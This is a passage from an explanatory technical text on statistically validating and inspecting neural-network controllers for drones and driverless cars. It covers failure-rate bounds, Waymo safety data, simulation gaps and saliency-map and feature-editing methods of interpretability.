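A better argument for keeping some credit comes from a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A contributor who signs as Lorenzo objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its accident-free miles were all anyone knew about it. He argues that nobody builds such a vehicle without many precautions, so the useful calculation is how much the accident-free miles add to people's existing confidence. He and his colleagues have since extended the reasoning to cars that change.

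An invented example shows the strength and the weakness of this approach. Before any flights, engineers believe there is a 90 per cent chance that the drone's failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. After only 3,000 flights without a failure, the probability of the worse rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If the worse rate is instead 1 in 5,000, still twice the target, the same flights reduce its probability only to 6 per cent. The result depends largely on what the engineers believed beforehand and which possibilities they considered. Lorenzo concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence before it.

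### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation targets are much stricter than the drone's. According to Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand.

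Butler and Finelli used an even stricter figure, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, which means 10 billion hours between failures on average. They calculated that seeing a single failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years of testing with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel. They concluded that nobody can establish such reliability by experiment, and that engineers must either accept a lower target or give up on measuring it.

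Testing can still support milder targets. The taxiway sign detector described earlier belonged to a system that was allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, and about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would support that claim. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its top safety level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

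Butler and Finelli found that faster computers can shorten testing for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing for their target takes only 1.3 years. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up testing on a single machine.

However, modern simulators can run thousands of copies at once. If the hypothetical drone had the one-in-a-billion target, and its simulator ran ten times faster than real time on 10,000 computers, 3 billion simulated hours would take about three and a half years, which is expensive but conceivable. The problem is then the simulator's accuracy. If it leaves out something that happens once in 100 million hours and always causes a breach, the true rate is at least ten times the target, yet the simulation could still show no breaches. To rely on the result,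 the developer would have to know that whatever the simulator omits causes less than about one breach per billion hours.

### Road deaths and what driverless mileage now shows

Kalra and Paddock applied the same bound to driving. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

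To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, a fleet has to record about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. If the fleet's death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, a test of 5 billion miles has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes 11 billion miles. "Driving to Safety" concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

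Ten years later, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, is close to the smallest of these figures. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from just over 220 million through March (Waymo, 2026). At about 50 million miles a quarter, its fleet will soon pass 275 million, if it has not already.

That does not settle the question about deaths, because at least one occurred during those miles. According to the Arizona news report *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. This crash counts because Waymo compares crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and any further deaths raise it again. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also reports that the company does not yet have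 enough miles to separate out fatal crashes.

Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its rate of serious-injury crashes with that of human drivers. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, a reduction of 95 per cent. This implies about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles support a rate of at most 0.029 per million miles with 95 per cent confidence, about a seventh of the benchmark rate of 0.21. The benchmark is an estimate based on police reports and adjusted for where Waymo drives, but it would have to be several times too high to reverse the result.

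Waymo analysed its own data, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, studied 50 million miles driven by Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. According to Clubic, the institute also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, but in Austin the cars' crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. An overall rate can therefore hide a place where the cars do no better. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the institute's president warned that the current system of data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

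Waymo's figures are consistent with the argument of Kalra and Paddock, who asked what a developer can show *before* release. Waymo gathered its miles after release, with a commercial service of some 4,000 cars. Its total also spans several years, while a strict count for one frozen policy would include only the miles since its last change. A version that served for one quarter would have about 50 million miles. Even without a death, these would only support an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. The figures also don't apply to a controller like the bridge drone's, because Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras.

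### Testing hard conditions more often

Ordinary sampling wastes most flights on easy conditions. *Importance sampling* lets the tester fly more often in hard ones and then correct for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and g(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ wᵢ · Iᵢ, with wᵢ = f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

where Iᵢ is 1 if flight i breached the limit and 0 if it did not. A scenario that is ten times as common in the test as in real use gets a weight of a tenth.

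One operator of the invented drone flies mostly around midday, so low sun occurs in 1 per cent of real flights. The tester runs 1,000 test flights, 50 per cent of them with low sun. Each low-sun failure therefore counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. Five such failures, and none in ordinary light, give an estimated failure rate of 5 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 flights would have included about ten with low sun and would probably have contained no failures.

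The estimate is sensitive to failures in ordinary light, though. Each one weighs 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, so a single one would raise the estimate from 1 to about 21 in 10,000. Even 500 clean flights in ordinary light are consistent with a failure rate there of up to 0.6 per cent, about 60 times the target. Importance sampling saves flights only to the extent that the tester correctly identifies the conditions in which failures occur. The tester must also know how common those conditions are. If low sun occurs in 3 per cent of flights instead of 1 per cent, the five failures give an estimate of 3 in 10,000.

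When conditions change during a flight, the weights can vary widely. Suppose the tester doubles the chance of a strong gust from 1 to 2 per cent in each of the hypothetical flight's 600 seconds. The weight of a flight is the product of 600 ratios, one for each second. A flight with 12 strong gusts gets a weight of about 0.1 and one with six gets about 6.5, so a few calm flights can dominate the result. The tester can reduce this variation by changing the probabilities only at moments that matter, such as when the drone is near a pier.

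Kalra and Paddock listed accelerated testing among the methods that could supplement road miles. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) places *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) among the methods that discover failures but do not supply a statistical guarantee for the decision to deploy.

### Guarantees from calibration

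*DEPLOY-RL* tries to provide that guarantee with *conformal risk control*, a technique that corrects predictions based on how wrong earlier ones were. The result is a decision to deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge.

The method first searches for the boundary between conditions that a policy handles and conditions that it does not. A small network turns a summary of that search into a predicted risk r̂ between 0 and 1. To find out how far to trust the prediction, Jang and colleagues trained about 500 other policies and ran each one in fresh scenarios, drawn from a declared mix of normal and difficult conditions. A policy that failed in more than 5 per cent of them counted as unsafe (y = 1), and otherwise as safe (y = 0). The error that matters is predicting too little risk:

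s = max(0, y − r̂)

They sort the 500 values of s and take the 451st smallest, q, so about 90 per cent of the values are at most q. A new policy may be deployed only if r̂ + q is at most 0.05. An unsafe policy can pass this test only if its s exceeds q. The probability of that is at most 10 per cent if the new policy is *exchangeable* with the 500, meaning that it might just as well have been any one of them. This argument needs no model of the policies.

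Calibration requires fresh scenarios because, as Jang and colleagues point out, the search deliberately concentrates points near the boundary, and calibrating on those points would overrepresent rare conditions and invalidate the guarantee. Their other assumptions include a prediction network that stays fixed and was trained on separate policies. Most developers pick the best of several policies, which breaks exchangeability.

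The tests used simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, neither of which involved a camera. Of the policies the method deployed, 4.4 per cent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best of the 14 alternatives. It reached a definite decision for 88.6 per cent of policies. But when real conditions differed from the declared mix by 30 per cent, the share of unsafe deployments rose to 19.4 per cent. Regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2 per cent.

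The guarantee is weaker than these measurements. It limits the chance that a policy is both unsafe *and* deployed, averaged over all policies considered for deployment. If the rule deploys 30 out of 100 policies and ten of those 30 are unsafe, it meets the 10 per cent limit even though a third of the deployed policies are unsafe. If only 8 per cent of all policies are unsafe, a rule that deploys every policy also meets the limit.

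A 5 per cent threshold is also too loose for the invented drone, whose target of 1 in 10,000 is 500 times stricter. Sorting 500 policies into safe and unsafe at that level would take around 30,000 flights each, or 15 million in all. If each flight took a minute to compute, a thousand computers could finish in about ten days, but the developer would first have to train 500 policies to judge one.

Levy and Perl start from single images instead. In their framework, a regulator sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or scratches on the lens. A tool called RoMA disturbs an image at random many times, each time recording the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those confidences follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates how often one would be high enough to cause an error. A second tool,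 gRoMA, averages the result over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

This suits an outside assessor because it needs no access to the weights and anyone can repeat it. But a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 lies far out in the tail, and a distribution can pass a test for normality and still be far from normal there. In one check of a language model's robustness to typing errors, RoMA estimated 94.44 per cent where exact counting gave 94.61. The gap of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is 17 times the 0.01 per cent failure rate allowed for the invented drone.

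The margin is a bigger obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. To claim a rate below δ with an error chance of α, the margin itself must not exceed δ, so the number of images has to be at least

n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

With δ = 1 in 10,000 and α = 0.05, the formula gives 150 million images, compared with 29,956 for the zero-failure bound. Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with an emergency braking system. For a target of one in a billion and 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives 2.3 × 10^18 images. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and present the braking case as a proof of concept, without measured results.

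The units also differ, because the braking target is a rate per hour of operation and gRoMA's result is a probability per disturbed image. At ten images a second, an error rate of one in a billion per image could mean 36 errors per million hours, which is 36,000 times the target. Like any error rate for single images, gRoMA's result is weak evidence of how the closed loop behaves.

### From the simulator to the bridge

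All of these calculations can use simulated flights. For the invented drone, 20 computers would take about a day to run 29,956 of them. The result is a failure rate in the simulator. How it relates to the failure rate at a real bridge depends on the simulation gap, which has several sources for a camera-based controller.

*Rendering* determines how surfaces look in a simulated image. A cable thinner than a pixel may be missing from that image, even though a real camera shows it as a faint grey line.

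The *lens* bends straight edges and collects dirt. With a 90-degree field of view, a pier 1 m wide fills 14 of the 84 pixels across the hypothetical drone's image from 3 m away, and about 17 from 2.5 m. A lens that stretches the pier's image by three pixels can therefore make the pier look half a metre closer than it is.

*Exposure* changes when the drone flies out from under the deck into sunlight. If the camera needs half a second to adjust, the policy makes five decisions on nearly white images, which a simulator with fixed exposure never produces.

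*Delay* matters because the drone keeps moving between taking a picture and responding to it. At 1 m/s, the drone travels 15 cm during a 150-millisecond delay, enough to reduce a simulated minimum distance of 2.1 m to a real one of 1.95 m.

*Dynamics* covers the rest of the motion. A simulated move may shift the drone by exactly 10 cm, but the distance a real drone moves depends on its momentum, its battery and the wind around the pier.

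Paired runs measure the combined effect. The tester flies the real drone, records the starting position, wind and sun, and repeats the flight in the simulator with the same policy and conditions. The tester then compares the robustness values of the two flights. Let D be the simulated value minus the real one, so that a positive D means the simulator overstated the robustness.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, D averages 12 cm. The tester then adds the measured delay to the simulator, repeats the 100 simulated flights and finds an average of 3 cm, which identifies delay as the main cause. To test the effect of the camera images separately, the tester can also render a picture from each recorded position and check whether the policy chooses the same move as it did with the real picture, since wind and momentum can't cause a disagreement in this check.

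Turning such pairs into a guarantee is much harder. For any margin m, a real breach requires either that the simulated flight came within m of breaching or that D was larger than m. So

P(real breach) ≤ P(simulated value < m) + P(D > m)

The simulator can make the first term very small, but bounding the second requires real flights. If the tester chooses a margin of 0.5 m beforehand and none of the invented drone's 100 pairs has a D above it, the zero-failure bound limits the second term to 3 per cent, which is 300 times the target. Reducing it to 0.5 in 10,000 would take about 60,000 real flights, twice as many as testing the drone without a simulator. Any claim that needs fewer real flights therefore relies on an assumption about D, such as that it follows a normal distribution far beyond the observed values.

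Published checks of simulators are often less direct than this. Jang and colleagues compared their paper-mill simulator with production records it had not been fitted to, checking the spread of each measured quantity, how its successive values were related, and how the process responded to a sudden change. A simulator can pass these checks and still be wrong about the rare conditions in which a policy fails. The earlier comparison of taxiing runs with true and generated images was closer to a paired test, since the aircraft started from the same nine positions both times, but only the source of the images changed.

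Jang and colleagues state that their guarantees hold relative to the simulator. They recommend validating the simulator, recalibrating regularly and running the policy in *shadow mode*, where it receives real inputs while another controller is in charge. For the hypothetical drone, a pilot would fly while software logged the moves the policy would have made. This exposes the policy to real lenses and light at no extra risk. But the pilot's flying determines which images the policy receives, so shadow mode cannot show whether the policy would have recovered from its own mistakes.

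Without paired runs, the developer can use simulated rates to reject a poor policy or to choose which of two versions of a policy to test in real flights first, though the simulator's faults may favour one of them. If 29,956 simulated flights finish without a breach, they support a claim of at most one breach in 10,000 flights, but only for the simulator version and the wind, light and camera settings used.

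## Inspecting the network with images

If the hypothetical bridge drone breaches its limit twice in 30,000 simulated flights, its developer can't tell why from the count, but can look for a cause inside the network. Nobody can interpret 676,915 weights by reading them, but software can turn them into pictures. In 2018, Luo and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on their cube-collecting drone and, as far as they knew, were the first to apply them to a cyber-physical system.

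### Three kinds of picture

*t-SNE*, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, arranges many camera pictures on one map. For each picture, software records the outputs of a hidden layer. In the invented bridge drone's last hidden layer, that is a list of 256 numbers. Two pictures that the network treats alike have similar lists, even if their pixels differ. The algorithm turns the distances between lists into probabilities of being neighbours:

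p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the lists for pictures i and j, σᵢ sets how far picture i's neighbourhood reaches, and the sum covers every picture except i. If a picture has only two possible neighbours, at distances 1 and 2, and σ is 1, their probabilities are 82 and 18 per cent. The algorithm then scatters the pictures over a flat sheet, computes similar probabilities from their distances on the sheet, and moves them until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. The engineer colours each picture by the action that the policy chose. A flat map cannot preserve all the distances between lists of 256 numbers. The algorithm puts keeping close neighbours together ahead of preserving larger distances, so the gap between two far-apart clusters means little.

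*Class visualisation* generates a picture that makes the policy favour a chosen action a:

s* = the picture s that maximises π(a | s)

Unlike training, this method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture. The software can start from random noise. It calculates whether brightening each pixel would make the action more probable, brightens or darkens all the pixels slightly to match, and repeats. Luo and colleagues mention a picture generated this way from a photo classifier's "saxophone" output. It contained a saxophone and the outline of a man, because the network had learned a bias in its training photographs.

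*Grad-CAM*, or gradient-weighted class activation mapping, produces a saliency map, which marks the regions of one picture that contributed to one action. A convolutional layer has several *channels*, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM first gives every channel a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂π(a | s) / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions. The derivative measures how much the action's probability would change if that activation rose slightly. The brightness of the map at each position is then

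Mᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2, and their activations at one position are 2 and 3. The position's brightness is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. If the second activation were 6, the sum would be −0.2 and the position would stay black. The map therefore leaves out evidence against the action. If a pier makes the bridge drone less likely to move towards the bridge, the pier is dark on the map for "towards", even if it is the most important thing in the picture, so an engineer has to look at the maps for all three moves.

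The maps are also coarse. The last convolutional layer of the bridge drone's network has a 9 by 9 grid, and each position responds to a patch of 20 by 20 pixels. Software stretches those 81 values over the whole picture, so a bright patch can't show whether the policy responded to a thin cable or to the concrete behind it.

### What the pictures showed in 2018

Luo and colleagues compared three policies for the cube task. One almost always collected all the cubes, one had trained only briefly and learned nothing, and one moved only forward and right.

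| Method | Good policy | Barely trained policy | Forward-and-right policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | Pictures with the same action mostly lay together, grouped by content | Actions scattered all over the map | No "left" pictures, mostly "forward", some "right" |
| Class visualisation | An obstruction on the side of the chosen move | Noise for every action | A clear picture only for "right", with a faint response on the left for "left" |
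| Grad-CAM | Nearest cube brightest, then the second cube | All three actions about equally probable, wherever the cubes were | Horizon brighter than anything else, no response to a cube on the left |

Some of these findings did not require looking inside the network. Counting the moves would have shown the missing left turns as clearly as the t-SNE map did. For the barely trained policy, the useful information in each Grad-CAM picture came from a small diagram of the action probabilities in the corner.

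The generated pictures showed something a tally could not, which is that the forward-and-right policy still responded faintly to an obstruction on the left, but its preference for "forward" overwhelmed that response. Luo and colleagues traced this to the overly high learning rate mentioned earlier, and report that lowering it fixed the problem. The pictures narrowed down the possible causes, but an engineer needed to know how REINFORCE works to connect the faint response to the learning rate. A programming error that gave a smaller reward for cubes on the left might have produced much the same pictures.

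It is also unclear how much of a discovery this was. The paper introduces the third policy as one trained to avoid boxes on the left, and only later describes its behaviour as an accident of the learning rate. Either way, the team already knew what was wrong with each policy when they interpreted its pictures. A real test of a debugging tool would have been to give the pictures to engineers who were unaware of the faults. The team also didn't measure anything, such as the share of a map's brightness that fell on cubes, or try a second task. They considered the three methods inadequate on their own, partly because reinforcement learning produces sequences of decisions and the pictures show each moment separately.

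The paper's most interesting finding is the bright horizon in the map, which it calls odd but does not investigate further. If the policy was steering by the horizon, it might fail wherever the skyline looked different, but a map alone cannot establish that the policy was steering this way.

### Maps that do not depend on the policy

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has nothing to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) checked for this in image classifiers with two tests in which a useful map should change. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In the second, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those from properly trained networks.

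Grad-CAM passed, as did a simpler method that maps how strongly each pixel affects the output. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp, attractive maps, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the team randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no network or training. Maps from another method, integrated gradients, can easily mislead the eye. They still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, although their signed values no longer correlated with the original ones.

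That supports the method in the drone study, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition. Passing it shows that the map depends on the weights, although an engineer can still misread the map. The developer of the bridge drone could repeat the first test on the actual policy in a few minutes, and should discard any method whose maps it leaves unchanged.

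### Moving the objects instead of blurring the pixels

*Perturbation saliency* needs no derivatives. Software blurs a small patch of the picture, runs the network again and records how much the outputs change, then repeats this for every patch to build a map of these changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used it on policies that play Atari games. They argued that the maps show whether a policy acts for the right or the wrong reasons, and reported that they helped non-experts reason about the policies.

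Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, questioned such conclusions. Blurring a patch produces a frame that the game could never display, so the network's response may not reflect how it normally plays. They collected 46 claims about policies from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three came with any further experiment. Practice has been slow to change. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the typical study as examining one trained agent in a few situations and judging the results by eye.

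Atrey and colleagues tested three claims by changing the state of the game and letting the game render the new image. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known explanation is that trained policies aim for a gap in the wall. The gap was bright in the saliency maps, which seemed to support this explanation. But when the team shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the gap became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right, so its brightness depended on its position on the screen. The map was therefore not evidence that the policy aimed for gaps, although it may have done so, since the team did not measure where the policy sent the ball.

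In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character. The team froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers, and ran 50 samples of each. Every change affected the total reward, usually because the character died early, so the maps had correctly highlighted the score as something that influenced play. But the maps hardly changed, whether the policy was playing well or badly, so they didn't show how the score influenced it.

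The third claim was that enemies become brighter as they approach, but the pattern people had seen wasn't there. In ordinary play the correlations were weak, and when the team moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and brightness was never stronger than 0.07.

Pong provides the clearest example of a misleadingly reassuring map. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its position is a good guide to the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that policies can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Yet according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as a tester would hope. A map can show that two cues affect the policy, but not which one the policy will follow when they disagree,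 so the shortcut becomes visible only when a tester alters the game. *HackAtari* (2024) supplies 50 such alterations for 16 Atari games.

### Editing the weights to test an explanation

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used a stricter test in which they changed the network. They trained a policy on the platform game CoinRun for about 2 billion steps, then traced how a hidden layer contributed to the network's estimate of success. They grouped these contributions into features that seemed to detect coins, enemies and circular saws.

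This helped explain individual failures. In one, a passing enemy briefly hid a saw, and the policy, which had no memory, jumped into the saw. In another episode, the estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for one step because a yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin.

To check their interpretation, they removed one feature at a time. If v is the direction of the saw feature, the edit changes each set of activations x to

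x − v · (v·x) / (v·v)

With x = (3, 2) and v = (1, 0), for example, the result is (0, 2), so the first number disappears and the second is unaffected. If v really represents saws, the edited policy should start running into saws and otherwise play as before. They tested each version on 10,000 levels:

| Levels failed because of | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
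| Original policy | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is much stronger evidence than a coloured map, because the interpretation correctly predicted which failures would increase. But the edited policy must have had other ways of detecting saws, since the original policy failed because of them more often, on 32.2 per cent of levels, when the team made the saws invisible. Finding a coin detector also doesn't show that a policy pursues coins, because other CoinRun policies ran past a coin that researchers had moved.

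The layer may have been readable only because the policy had trained on many different levels. Two researchers judged about 84 per cent of the features interpretable in policies trained on 100,000 levels, but only 20 per cent in policies trained on 100. The policies trained on 100 levels also completed fewer than two thirds of new levels, compared with over 99 per cent for the others. Hilton and colleagues suspect that varied training produces readable features, though they call the idea highly unproven. The judges could also partly guess which policy they were looking at, which may have biased their ratings. If the idea holds, a bridge drone trained on five simulated bridges would be less dependable and harder to inspect than one trained on many.

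Hilton and colleagues generated images to find out what hidden units respond to, but got only "featureless clouds of color", whatever settings they tried. Luo and colleagues had obtained readable images, perhaps because they generated them for whole actions in an environment that contained little except large cubes.

### Sparse features and named concepts

Recent work has moved from asking *where* in the picture a network responds to asking *what* it represents. Individual units are often no help, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a layer's outputs as a sum of features, chosen from a list much longer than the layer is wide. Training minimises

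reconstruction error + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

so that only a few features are active at once, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Ideally each feature then stands for one thing.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, applied this to robot arms controlled by large networks that receive camera images and a written instruction. They chose each feature's name from a fixed list, with entries such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They accepted a name only if it was true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature was active, in episodes not used to choose the name. They then held a feature at a high value while the simulated robot ran, to see whether the arm did what the name implied.

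In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movements. The arm moved in the named direction in at least 92 per cent of steps, up from at most 25 per cent. In another network, π0.5, the feature named for movement along one axis *reduced* movement in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent of steps. The name correctly described when the feature was active, but not its effect on movement. Similarly, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that coherent example pictures may not establish that a feature influences what the model does.

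Explaining failures proved harder than steering the arm. A language model diagnosed each failure from the record of active features, but named the right type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their list of concepts. Researchers also disagree about how common useful features are. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and argue that this share depends on how the autoencoder is built. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) advises against assuming that features separate cleanly. These networks learn largely from demonstrations, so the results apply only indirectly to a policy trained by trial and error.

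Hilton and colleagues had asked whether editing a network could improve its policy instead of damaging it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) changed the weights of a network trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban so that its internal plan extended further, and the network then solved a larger level it had previously failed to solve. After such an edit, the count of clean flights has to restart, as it does after retraining.

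Another approach builds the explanation into the policy. The first part of a *concept bottleneck* answers set questions about the picture, and the second part chooses the action from those answers alone. For the bridge drone, the questions might include "Is a pier closer than 2.5 m?" and "Is the drone drifting towards it?". Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a reviewer could check the second part line by line. The first part is still an opaque network, but testers can compare each answer with the simulator's true state. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that users can also correct wrong answers while the policy is running. The main weakness, which the same paper addresses, is that situations with identical answers may need different actions. For example, if no question covers gusts, the drone has to treat calm and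 windy approaches alike.

A named concept can also have little effect on performance. *Prism* (2026) tested 64 concepts in a Go-playing policy by replacing the moves chosen while each was active with random legal moves. For one concept, active in 15.4 per cent of positions, this cut the win rate against a standard program from 100 to 51.8 per cent. For three others, it lowered the win rate by 7 to 9 percentage points each, and for the remaining 60, by less than 5.

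Policies that would benefit from such tests now fly real drones. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a racing drone that has reached 21 m/s in real flight with a policy that maps pixels to motor commands. Its designers can decode physical quantities from the network's internal state while it flies. An engineer can compare a decoded position with a measured one, although a match does not prove that the policy uses the decoded position. In *Dream to Fly* (2025), Romero, Shenai and colleagues observed that their racing drone turned its camera towards richly textured parts of the gates, although no reward term specified where to point it. A tester could follow this up by flying the drone through plain gates.

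### Whether people understand the explanation

An accurate explanation doesn't help if its reader draws the wrong conclusion. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four policies for the game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: collecting dots, hunting ghosts, surviving or dying quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the policies and asked them to identify each policy's goal. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

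People who saw a saliency map were right 22.5 per cent of the time. For each of the four goals, their most common answer was wrong. They said they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but those answers were no more accurate than guesses. With a short video of the policy in a similar situation during training, accuracy was 53 per cent.

The participants were members of the public who spent about 14 minutes on the whole survey, and the map explained only the next move, so engineers with more time and more maps might do better. Still, the result conflicts with the earlier report that maps helped non-experts, and it shows that a reader's confidence does not measure how useful an explanation is. Concept bottlenecks need the same kind of test, and a doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), calls human studies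 of their usefulness the most pressing work.

### From a picture to an experiment

A picture can still be useful if the verifier draws a claim from it and then tries to refute that claim. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are bright, what the policy has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow. For the cube drone's odd map, the claim could be that the horizon is bright because the policy has learned to steer by it, and that the policy will therefore choose the same move wherever the cube is.

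The tester then changes one feature in the simulated scene. Here there are two to vary, the cube's position and the height of the horizon. In an invented test, the tester renders 200 scenes in all four combinations and records the average probability of "right":

| | Cube on the left | Cube on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal horizon | 30% | 32% |
| Raised horizon | 61% | 63% |

Moving the cube changes the probability by 2 percentage points and raising the horizon changes it by 31, so these results would support the claim. If the numbers were reversed, the tester should drop the claim, even if the horizon looked bright.

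The change must alter only the feature being tested. Tilting the camera would raise the horizon but also shift the cube within the picture, so either could explain the result. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention that alters more than intended *fat-hand*. Adding distant hills is better, but hills may also darken the background, so the tester needs a control with a darker background and the original horizon.

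A different move in a single picture may not matter, because later moves can correct it, so the next step is to compare whole flights. Suppose the bridge drone's map is also bright along the horizon. The tester runs 100 pairs of flights. In each pair, the starting position and gusts are the same, but one flight has a flat background and the other has hills. Suppose also that there are no breaches with the flat background and eight with the hills. If the hills made no difference, each breach would have been equally likely to occur in either flight of its pair, and the chance of all eight occurring with the same background would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8 per cent. The developer should then add the skyline to the scenario parameters, retrain with varied backgrounds, and repeat the test with hills that are new to the policy.

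The tester should decide beforehand how large an effect would count. Someone who tests 20 claims at the usual 5 per cent level can expect about one false alarm even if all 20 are wrong. A negative result can also mislead. The edited CoinRun policy still avoided many saws after losing its main saw feature, so a policy that flies well without a horizon may have switched to another cue.

### How much credit inspection deserves

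Inspection used this way helps with debugging, where a wrong guess only means running a few more simulated flights. It also helps with choosing tests, because engineers may notice a condition in a picture that nobody had listed, such as the skyline or the colour of the piers.

A third use is *investigating incidents*. If the bridge drone records every greyscale frame it receives, the recording of a ten-minute flight takes up about 42 megabytes. The policy is frozen and deterministic, so after a breach an investigator can feed it the same frames and get the same moves, then alter the frames to find out which feature changed the outcome. Without the frames, the investigator would have to reconstruct the light and the dirt on the lens.

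None of this shows that the drone meets its requirement. The requirement concerns the rate of breaches over whole flights, and the 29,956 flights needed to support it contain about 180 million decisions. An engineer might look at a few hundred maps. Even if the pier is bright in every one, the maps show only that it influenced the moves. The policy could be responding to the pier's distance or to a stain on it, and could still respond too late.

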